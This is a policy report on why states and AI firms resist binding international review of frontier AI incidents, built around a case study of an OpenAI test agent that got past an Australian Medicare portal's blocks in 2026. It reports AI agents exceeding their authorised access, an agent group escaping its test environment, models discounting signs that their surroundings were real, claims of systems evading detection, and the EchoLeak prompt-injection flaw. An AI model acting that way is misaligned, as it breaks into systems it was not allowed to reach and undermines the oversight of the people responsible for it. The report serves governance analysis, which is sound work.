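# Resistance by states and AI firms to binding international review of frontier AI incidents

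## What binding international review of an AI incident would involve

Binding international review of frontier AI incidents has been proposed, but no treaty yet provides for it. An outside body could investigate when an advanced AI system caused serious harm in another country, or nearly did, and the firm and government behind the system would be legally required to cooperate. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them (an agent is a model that acts through software tools such as a web browser). A small number of firms, most of them in the United States and China, build these systems, and people use them almost everywhere. So when a system causes harm abroad, the victims and the damaged systems are in one country, the affected state, while the developer holds most of the records that could explain the failure in its home state.

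### What counts as an incident

Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly over whether harm must have occurred. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) was written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legally protected rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It classes an event that could plausibly lead to such harm as a "hazard" instead. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act also defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. The AI Incident Database, a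 public archive of AI failures, also includes near misses.

The wider definition is more useful to a reviewer. It covers any event in which an AI system caused serious harm or gained unauthorised access, or came close to doing so. An agent that gets into a foreign government's computers, as one of OpenAI's did with an Australian Medicare portal in 2026, may injure nobody, and a rule that counts only harm could miss it. Near misses also provide most of the information, which an investigator who waits for a disaster would lose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

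*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of twenty countries outside the two leading AI powers, found that their sector rules in practice do not define a serious incident caused by a general-purpose model. Outside the EU and its members, none of the instruments in the survey sets a reporting deadline for incidents of a defined severity.

### Reporting, testing, review and liability

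Incident reporting means telling an authority that something happened, but it does not by itself let anyone check the account. For example, Perset and colleagues set out 29 criteria for describing an incident under the OECD scheme, seven of them mandatory, and leave each country to decide how it responds. The scheme's catalogue entry, the OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025), lists it as non-binding.

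Even a plain reporting system involves more choices than it first appears. Wei and Heim looked at nine safety-critical industries in the United States, among them aviation, nuclear power, rail and pharmaceuticals, and sorted the choices under seven headings:

- the policy goal, which is either learning or accountability
- who sends reports and who receives them
- whether the system covers safety, security or rights incidents
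- how far the risk must have materialised, from a latent hazard to actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who may know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does afterwards, from sharing information to an audit or regulatory action

Incident review differs from pre-release testing, in which testers look for failures they can anticipate. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models by agreement with developers, tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Sidhu and colleagues note that real use brings attacks, applications and behaviours that nobody foresaw, so a clean test result is little help in finding the cause of a particular incident six months later.

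Incident review starts with the event and traces the evidence back to a cause. It is hard to combine with judging liability, which means deciding who must pay or be punished, because people who expect a penalty have reason to keep quiet. Wei and Heim found that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare in practice because the two goals call for conflicting design choices. The United States separates the two in transport, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no regulatory authority. Wei and Heim count this among the reasons firms are willing to take part in its investigations.

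### Four parts of "binding"

Governments and firms may mean different things by "binding" review, which has at least four parts: a duty to report, access to evidence, the authority of the findings, and consequences for ignoring them. A state can accept any one of these without accepting the others.

The duty to report matters most where outsiders would never otherwise learn of an incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, observe that for most types of AI incident the early warning signs are visible almost only to the developer, which has the least incentive to report them. Even with a duty in place, loose wording can let companies avoid reporting. One study that Wei and Heim cite examined American state laws on data breaches, some of which exempted encrypted data. Under those exemptions, companies failed to report breaches in which the thief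 had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the gap saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches.

Access to evidence is the hardest part to provide for AI. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need. The core is the activity log, which records the instructions the agent received, the web pages or files it read, its written reasoning, the commands it issued and the results. Investigators also need the exact version of the model and of the surrounding software, a record of recent changes and, in serious cases, access to the system itself to rerun the event. This list could also include interviews with the staff who built and supervised the system.

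One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public notices describe what happened but omit the logs, the reasoning and the design of the defences, so an outsider cannot tell why the assistant followed the hidden instructions or whether the fix is adequate.

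Such evidence does not last. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers the option of having nothing stored unless the law required it. A treaty body that took two months to open a case could find no records. It would also need to establish that the model a firm hands over is the one that acted. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that the Act does not yet define a method for attesting a model's version.

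The findings of an international review can be binding or advisory. *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals* (Vermeer and Akande, 2019) contrasts a court or arbitral tribunal, whose decision legally binds both sides, with conciliation, in which a third party makes a recommendation that either side may decline. The EU's AI law provides for something close to conciliation. A scientific panel of independent experts may issue an alert about a general-purpose model, which may lead the EU's AI Office to evaluate the model and the European Commission to request access. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the panel itself cannot compel access or require anyone to act on its findings.

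Consequences could range from publicizing a refusal to fines or exclusion from a market. India's AI governance guidelines provide for a national incident database in which reporting carries no threat of penalty. A treaty could likewise exempt reporting from penalties and still punish a firm that destroyed its logs.

### Consent, and how a treaty reaches a firm

An international court or tribunal can hear a case against a state only if that state has consented. Vermeer and Akande call this a major difference from domestic law, under which a court can summon anyone within its state's jurisdiction without their consent. A state can consent after a dispute has arisen, by special agreement. It can also consent in advance, either by joining a treaty with a clause that sends future disputes to a court or by making a standing declaration that accepts the court's authority in disputes with other states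 that have done the same. Lawyers call the result of advance consent compulsory jurisdiction, because the other side can then bring a case without seeking consent again.

Most contentious cases at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, rest on consent given in advance. Of the 150 begun there up to December 2019, Vermeer and Akande count 111 that one state started alone on the basis of the other's earlier consent. The system of standing declarations, through which states can give this consent, was a compromise between small and middle powers, which wanted the court to have automatic authority over all legal disputes, and the leading great powers, which preferred to choose case by case. An AI review body would probably face the same division, made harder because the states best placed to refuse review are also those where the developers are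 based.

International bodies have less direct power over firms than over states. Only states can be parties before the International Court of Justice, and a treaty body has no inherent power to summon a company's engineers or copy its servers. It can normally do so only if a state with jurisdiction over the firm grants it that power, usually through a domestic law that obliges the firm to cooperate. The obvious candidate is the firm's home state, but an affected state can sometimes act on its own by setting conditions for firms that sell in its market, as the EU does. This works better for large markets than small ones, and less well when the logs and staff are overseas.

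### Reasons to refuse and reasons to accept

The objection firms can defend most easily is that a review could expose confidential information. The material that explains an incident may include private user data, unpublished safety defences and details of how the firm trained the model. Wei and Heim note that developers have been reluctant to share technical information of this kind and that competition may discourage voluntary reporting. Governments have a similar worry. A state that believes its firms are ahead could lose that lead if an inspection showed a rival how they work. It could also lose the lead if an inspection delayed a release for months, even if nothing leaked.

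Liability gives firms a reason to stay silent even where they have no secret to protect. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants warned that developers and governments may suppress information about a risk if disclosing it before a fix exists exposes them to legal or reputational damage. Liability also appears to discourage reporting in medicine, where 72% of physicians in one survey in Wei and Heim's review said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Firms that fear litigation may also keep fewer records, so if a review body passed its files straight to claimants' lawyers, those files might contain much less within a few years.

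Distrust of the reviewers is another problem, and aviation and rail offer a rough comparison. American pilots and other aviation staff send confidential safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and the regulator cannot use most of them for enforcement. The scheme has collected more than two million reports since 1975. When the rail regulator set up a similar programme, also under NASA, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, so a neutral host was evidently not enough. Reviewers of AI incidents would face doubts about their competence as well as their neutrality. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse incidents in depth, and a government might also suspect that some reviewers worked for a rival.

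The first argument for accepting binding review is that a common review body would let all developers learn from one firm's accident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes firms as having detailed logs of their own systems' failures but little information about anyone else's. *FLARE-AI* (2026) finds little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

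Binding review would also spread the burden of disclosure across firms. A firm that discloses alone gives information to its rivals and takes the bad publicity by itself, and a rule that applies to every competitor removes most of that disadvantage. Firms may want review to build public trust too, though this motive is harder to measure. A company in Microsoft's position after EchoLeak can say that it has fixed the fault, but customers may prefer to hear that from an independent reviewer with access to the logs. Without a single international process, firms may face many national ones. Wei and Heim report that 22 American federal agencies had at least 45 cybersecurity incident reporting requirements between them, some of them duplicates. A developer that expects similar or harsher requirements for AI could rationally ask for a single review under rules it had helped to write.

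### A worked example

In this invented example, ten serious AI incidents occur in a year. Firms in state A cause eight of them, and firms in states B and C cause one each. Each review places a burden of 5 units on the firm's home state, in staff time, delay and exposed secrets. It also gives every state 1 unit of benefit from prevention, because everyone can then correct the same fault.

| | State A | State B |
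|---|---|---|
| Incidents from its own firms | 8 | 1 |
| Gain from ten reviews | 10 | 10 |
| Cost at 5 units per review | 40 | 5 |
| Net result | −30 | +5 |
| Cost at 1 unit per review | 8 | 1 |
| Net result | +2 | +9 |

At a loss of 5 units per review, A loses 40 to gain 10 and refuses, while B loses 5 to gain 10 and accepts. A may care about safety as much as B does but have more incidents to review. If better protection of secrets cuts the loss to 1 unit per review, A loses 8 to gain 10 and accepts. A breaks even at 1.25 units per review, so modest safeguards would not be enough to make it accept. This is why managed access, the inspection rules that let a site prove compliance while shielding its secrets, matters so much to the states with the most to inspect.

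B's answer depends on A's. If A stays out, only two reviews take place, and at the higher cost B would give up 5 units to gain 2. Compensation could also bring A in. With six states in the treaty, ten reviews at the higher cost produce 60 units of benefit for 50 of cost, so the other five could in principle cover A's loss of 30 and still gain overall, though they would have to agree on who pays.

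The example leaves out the option of benefiting without joining. If the body publishes its findings to the world, A can stay outside, bear no cost and still gain 2 units from the two reviews of other countries' incidents, the same as its net gain from joining at the lower cost. Restricting the findings to members would restore the incentive to join but leave everyone else exposed to known faults. The example also leaves out rivalry. At the lower cost A gains 2 and B gains 9, and a government that measures itself against B may count that as a loss. The arithmetic also treats a state and its firms as one actor, although the firm bears much of the cost and the public gets much of the benefit, and it gives every incident the same weight.

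### Deciding which incidents need an international response

No international body could review everything, so it would need a rule for choosing. The most developed proposal is the set of eight criteria that Gomez and colleagues published in 2026, drawing on rules from public health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety. An assessor works through them in order:

1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion, such as one for military use, take the event out of scope?
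3. Did the event involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), or loss of the developer's control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they belong together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require cooperation across borders?
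7. Has irreversible damage in one country had effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

The outcome is "escalate", meaning the incident needs international coordination; "alert", meaning sharing information or offering help; or "discard". A yes to the third question leads to immediate escalation, without waiting for proof of harm. The reason, according to Gomez and Machado in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, is that the time to intervene is short and a developer whose weights are stolen is unlikely to see what the thief does with them.

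The team then tested the criteria on ten documented incidents to see whether each would have triggered a response, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied the facts to see when the answer changed. Five incidents would have been escalated: a cyber-espionage campaign by a Chinese-linked group using Anthropic's Claude Code, a flood of non-consensual sexualised images from the Grok chatbot, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two Russian-linked influence operations. Two would have produced alerts: an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Three would have been discarded: an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed, the Israeli military's use of AI to select targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later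 carried out a school shooting.

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events but were hard to apply to harm that builds up. The Grok images appeared at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour, and no single image would have met the threshold. Together they did, but the severity scale did not properly cover distress or loss of dignity. Neither the images nor the psychological harm reached level 4, the normal threshold, in any one category, so both escalations depended on a judgement about the aggregate harm.

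Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are few and that other assessors might decide some of them differently. The same people wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, with no independent set of correct answers to compare against. The exercise is therefore better evidence of where the rules are hard to apply than of how accurate they are. The second criterion may matter most to states that host developers. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions of their own and defer to those already in law, so a government that wanted to keep an incident away from foreign reviewers would have an incentive to classify the system as military.

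## OpenAI's agent in an Australian government portal, June to November 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called it the first incident of its kind reported to any government (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026). The intrusion did little harm and OpenAI offered to help from its first message, but Australia depended on the company for most of what it learned about the agent.

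### The intrusion and the warning

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes at length a later statement in which the company said it had given the model a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics.

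The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Canberra time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia. The portal blocked it repeatedly, but the agent found a way around the blocks. It ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own.

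Almost eight weeks passed before anyone at OpenAI recorded the Medicare intrusion, and Australian agencies had not noticed it. OpenAI started looking only after a separate incident in July, when its agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. It then searched through "billions" of training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the intrusion internally by 12 August. That date comes from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a day-by-day reconstruction in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. It draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

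OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Canberra time, its security team emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. The team described the flaw in general terms, listed some of what the model had done on the server, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. It said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials.

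### Two weeks inside the Australian government

Services Australia's security staff found the email on the afternoon of 11 September, during a daily check of the mailbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend they began testing whether the flaw was real. On 15 September they confirmed it and notified the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence agency. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute nine days after the original email.

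Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government was formally told of the incident, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a digest of other outlets' reporting. OpenAI's security team already had a record of the incident by then, but Altman may not have known about it.

OpenAI gave Australian officials a technical briefing on 22 September. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said that until then officials had not clearly understood what the agent had done, National Herald reported in *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. In the tabled messages, government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

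Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, Australian time, while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. He objected to both OpenAI's delay and its use of a public mailbox (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He announced a taskforce, referred the incident to a parliamentary committee on AI and said the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. That same week he had signed a statement by more than twenty leaders calling for international control of frontier AI. A journalist asked whether he had timed the announcement to support that call, and Albanese answered that the government had been establishing the facts.

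OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it accepted that its models had used Australian government websites in unauthorised ways and that it should have responded better. It promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response taskforce, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to the parliamentary committee in October. He told members that staff could now stop a training run if a model misused the internet, and that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

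### Who investigated, and with what evidence

Services Australia itself tested the flaw, and ASD helped with a forensic investigation of the portal and surrounding systems. The prime minister's department led the taskforce, which carried out what the government called a rapid review. The other members were ASD, the cyber security coordinator, the Office of AI, the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, which had missed the intrusion and now helped to review the response to it.

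Australia could learn a good deal about the incident from its own servers. Its staff confirmed that the flaw existed, saw that the agent had written files to an internal server, and found no sign of a wider compromise of the Services Australia network. They also knew what the portal contained, so the government did not have to rely on OpenAI to assure the public that there were no patient records to steal. Marles said the portal held aggregated data on the use of health care and no individual claims, bank details or medical histories, according to the newspaper Cyprus Mail.

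OpenAI held most of the information needed to explain the incident, including the agent's instructions, the record of its actions, details of the model and its missing safeguards, and the results of the retrospective search. A server log can record a command, but not the task behind it or why the agent continued after the portal had refused it. Australia also could not tell from its own systems what the same model had done elsewhere. According to FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing*, Albanese later said that agents had reached information they should not have in dozens of other cases, and that he had not known of these when he spoke in New York. Agents had also got into American government sites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, so the United States was both OpenAI's home state and an affected state.

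OpenAI changed its account of whether the model had accessed credentials, the passwords or keys that open a system. In the email of 10 September, its security team reported no evidence of such access. The statement of 28 September, as carried by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. The company may have learned more between the two dates. But a security team that relied on the first version might have left those credentials unchanged, and the Australian government has published nothing that would let an outsider check either version against the logs.

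On 24 September Marles described the activity of OpenAI's models on three other Australian sites as apparently normal and confined to public information, according to Information Age. But days later OpenAI reported that its agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a Victorian health reporting system. OpenAI could not say how much of the material they should have been able to see. The agents had also tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI reported no access to individual records at any of the three sites.

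A criminal investigation might have given Australia a way to demand evidence, but in November the Australian Federal Police said they had not opened one and had received no formal report of a crime, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Australian law already prohibits computer intrusion, and Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that governments should try enforcing such laws before writing new ones. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", which suggests the difficulty lay in proving what the company knew or intended.

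### The rapid review and the planned law

On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but it withheld the report and its findings. Albanese suggested that this was for national security reasons. The public knows of the findings only through ministers, who said that the agent had obtained no personal details, that the direct effects were minor and that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate. Marles added that the review had found Australia's cyber defences to be strong. That may be true in general, but this intrusion went undetected until OpenAI reported it. Without the report, nobody outside government can judge how the reviewers reconciled that with their finding.

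The review was also narrower than an incident investigation. Albanese had asked the taskforce to decide whether the government's existing processes were suitable for AI-related cyber incidents and to consider possible legal responses, which it could do without establishing why the model behaved as it did.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), from a website that tracks AI incidents, quotes the recommendations that matter most to developers. The third is that the government consider mandatory reporting, within a fixed time, of cyber incidents caused by agents and of "misaligned" behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. The fourth concerns protection for firms that disclose incidents and near misses, and would build on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how authorities can use information against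 the firm that volunteered it. The eighth is that officials consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, and a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm.

Other recommendations address the government's own weaknesses. Agencies would get clearer instructions on when to escalate a report, and would shut down or isolate systems that don't need to be online. Services Australia has already closed the Medicare portal and moved its data to a more secure system. EconoTimes noted in *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) that none of the 18 recommendations creates a reporting duty or sets a start date.

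The duties are supposed to come from legislation that the government plans to introduce in 2027, with more detail promised by the end of 2026. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six proposed obligations for frontier AI companies operating in Australia:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
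- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of the models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. The government has not decided which companies the law would cover, what would count as an incident, how quickly firms would have to report one, or whether firms that report would get any protection.

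As announced, the plan covers the reporting duty and penalties of binding review more clearly than access to evidence. None of the six obligations expressly requires a firm to preserve its logs after an incident or give them to an investigator. Parliament could add this requirement to the evaluation duty, but investigating what a model did on a particular day requires different records from evaluating the model. Piper Alderman expects that the drafters will have to weigh outside scrutiny against firms' concerns about proprietary models and commercially sensitive information.

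In early advice sent on 12 October, the parliamentary committee went further, recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training models in Australia. That condition gives Australia leverage only if companies want to train there. The government is trying to attract them, partly because it expects local training to give it more "access and influence". The companies want changes to copyright law, which the government has said it will not weaken for them. Australia may therefore have to bargain for access that a state hosting the developers could require by law.

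### Other intrusions during tests in 2026

The Hugging Face incident, which prompted OpenAI's search, began during an evaluation in July. A group of agents escaped their test environment, worked together and reached the company's production systems, which serve its customers. OpenAI disclosed the incident the same month. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body, regarded it as unusually clear evidence of how people could lose control of AI, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The panel assesses evidence about AI but has no power to demand a firm's logs. In mid-September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misaligned behaviour by its agents and announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases.

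Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic assessed its own models and judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. British government testers reported a separate case, so outsiders with access can also find such incidents.

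Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a report from the local Ukrainian news site bzh.life, dates the Gemini intrusions to May. If that is right, the public learned of them about four months later, a somewhat longer delay than in the Medicare case. Press coverage such as Cyprus Mail's mentions the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents but does not report who first noticed them, when they did so, or whether anyone outside the firms examined the evidence. Without those details, the firms' delays cannot be fairly compared with OpenAI's.

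The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, and those that Meta and Google confirmed, all happened in tests before the models reached customers. Rules that apply only when a company releases a product could miss such incidents. The model that entered the Medicare portal was never on sale in Australia, so a reporting duty tied to products on the Australian market could have missed that incident. Australia's proposal to cover every stage of development would avoid this problem for companies that operate there, but not for a foreign developer with no Australian business.

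### What binding review would have changed

Albanese's announcement came 97 days after the intrusion. The delay had stages with different causes, and review after the event would have done little to shorten the longest one.

| Stage, in Australian dates | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion to OpenAI's internal record (19 June to 12 August) | up to 54 days | monitoring of test runs as they happen |
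| Internal record to email (12 August to 10 September) | 29 days | a reporting deadline |
| Email to public announcement (10 to 24 September) | 14 days | a staffed government contact point |

A reporting deadline usually starts when a firm becomes aware of an incident, though how existing legal deadlines would apply to this timeline depends on each law. A deadline would have put pressure on OpenAI during the 29 days, but it could not have helped while the company was unaware of the incident. Australia could have shortened the last stage without a treaty.

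Binding review could have prevented the intrusion only by passing on lessons from an earlier one. The obvious candidate is the Gemini case, if it did occur in May. Google would have had to notice and report it almost at once, and a review body would have had to warn other developers within weeks that agents under test could reach real systems. OpenAI would then have had to apply the warning to a statistics question, which probably looked less risky than a hacking exercise. It seems unwise to count on all of these steps happening in time, although a standing system for sharing such warnings would have had a better chance of preventing the incidents later in the summer.

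The more certain benefit of international review would have been a reliable account of the incident. Reviewers with access to OpenAI's records could have established whether the agent took credentials and whether anyone could have used them. They could also have tested the retrospective search by independently checking a sample of runs. The search covered billions of runs, but its size is little help in estimating how many intrusions it missed. An international body could have asked which other countries OpenAI's agents had affected and whether each had received a warning. It would also have taken control of the timing of publication from a government that was arguing for AI controls at the UN that week.

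Australia might not have welcomed every part of a full review, which would have examined its ageing portal, its failure to detect the intruder and the days its officials took to pass on the warning. The government kept its own report secret and might have wanted similar limits on an international one. Affected states therefore have their own reasons to restrict review, even when the developer is foreign.

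OpenAI has a reasonable defence of its conduct after August. It found the intrusion through its own search, reported it to the agency concerned and offered evidence in the first email, twelve days before the technical briefing. Australia was therefore responsible for some of its delay in understanding the incident. Because the company cooperated, the case is weak evidence about the value of legal compulsion, which matters most when a firm refuses. A firm that had never searched its old runs would have had nothing to report and no reason to apologise to the prime minister. A treaty that required firms to report known incidents but not to search for them would therefore reward firms for searching less.

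A review body might not have taken the case. Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, the low harm suggests an alert rather than escalation, unless the assessor decides that the developer had lost control of the agent. OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend, but it ran the test and could presumably have stopped it if anyone had been watching. A home state that wanted to avoid a foreign review would argue that this was a lapse in supervision, not a loss of control.

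## The proposal for a UN institution on frontier AI and the American refusal, September 2026

On 21 September 2026, two days before Australia disclosed the Medicare intrusion, 22 political leaders asked UN members to consider creating an international institution for frontier AI. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the appeal at UN headquarters in New York. President Donald Trump rejected international control of the technology the next day, and a White House official repeated this position in the Security Council on 23 September.

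### What the leaders asked for

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) makes three requests, one each to companies, governments and the UN's members. The table compares each request with the four parts of binding review: a duty to report, access to evidence, authority of the findings, and consequences.

| Request | Addressed to | Relation to binding review |
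|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing before deployment, and independent evaluation | Companies | None directly, since testing looks for future failures |
| "Sufficient access" for qualified evaluators | Companies | Resembles access to evidence, but for assessing risks, not past events |
| Shared reporting of serious safety incidents | Governments and regional organisations | Reporting only, with no one to check the reports |
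| Explore an institution that could set standards and "enable verification" | UN member states | Could become binding review if a treaty gave it access to firms |
| The same institution to convene states when models pass capability thresholds | UN member states | None directly, since an incident would not trigger it |

None of this is binding review as it stands. The leaders want testing to be mandatory, but they ask companies to write it into their own protocols and do not say who would enforce it. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, described them as urging binding safety measures, which goes further than their statement does. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) more accurately notes that the statement creates no agency or compulsory testing regime and leaves the thresholds undefined.

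"Verification" is the most important and least clear word in the text. It could mean confirming that a firm's published test results are accurate, or sending inspectors to read the firm's logs. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison suggests the second meaning, because the agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites under agreements with each state. But their main task is to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. An AI institution closely modelled on the agency might check whether a developer was keeping to agreed limits but have no power to investigate why an agent had broken into a foreign server.

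Most of these provisions would not have covered the Medicare case. OpenAI never meant to release the model, so a rule about testing before deployment might not have applied. There is also no reason to think the model had passed a new capability threshold that morning. Only the shared reporting of incidents clearly fits the case, but governments would have had to start that reporting, and they did not yet know about the incident.

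The signatories came from twenty countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are in Europe, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, and the others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*), a reason most of the signatories would probably share.

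At the launch, none of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia) had signed. The intrusions that developers disclosed or confirmed that summer involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all American companies. Some signatories, such as Canada, have smaller AI developers, but judging by the 2026 incidents, they were more likely to be affected by an intrusion than to be home to the developer whose model was involved. An inspection regime would therefore have placed little burden on them.

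### The Security Council meeting

France used its presidency of the Security Council in September to call a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. The Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but this was its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI gives more people access to expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry that could be used in an attack.

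The Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member when it finds a threat to international peace. It could in principle order an unwilling state to admit investigators, but any permanent member can veto such an order, so the Council could not impose a review on the United States or China against their wishes. The September meeting was a briefing. A European diplomat told reporters beforehand that its purpose was to draw attention to the practical risks (The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*).

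Four outsiders spoke: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Bengio told the Council that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he also called for licensing of frontier AI. Licensing would give a regulator more power than incident review does, because the regulator could make cooperation a condition of granting a licence.

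OpenAI's agents had broken into Delangue's company two months before he spoke. He wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, but he warned against fear-based accounts of AI and said the greater danger was the concentration of powerful systems among a few companies and countries (dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026)).

### The American case

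Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, based the refusal first on democratic accountability. He told the Council that Americans' elected representatives would make the rules for Americans, and that other governments should do the same for their own people (News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026)). This argument is serious because a UN reviewer who ordered an American company to change a model would not be accountable to American voters, and governments that compete with the United States might help choose that reviewer.

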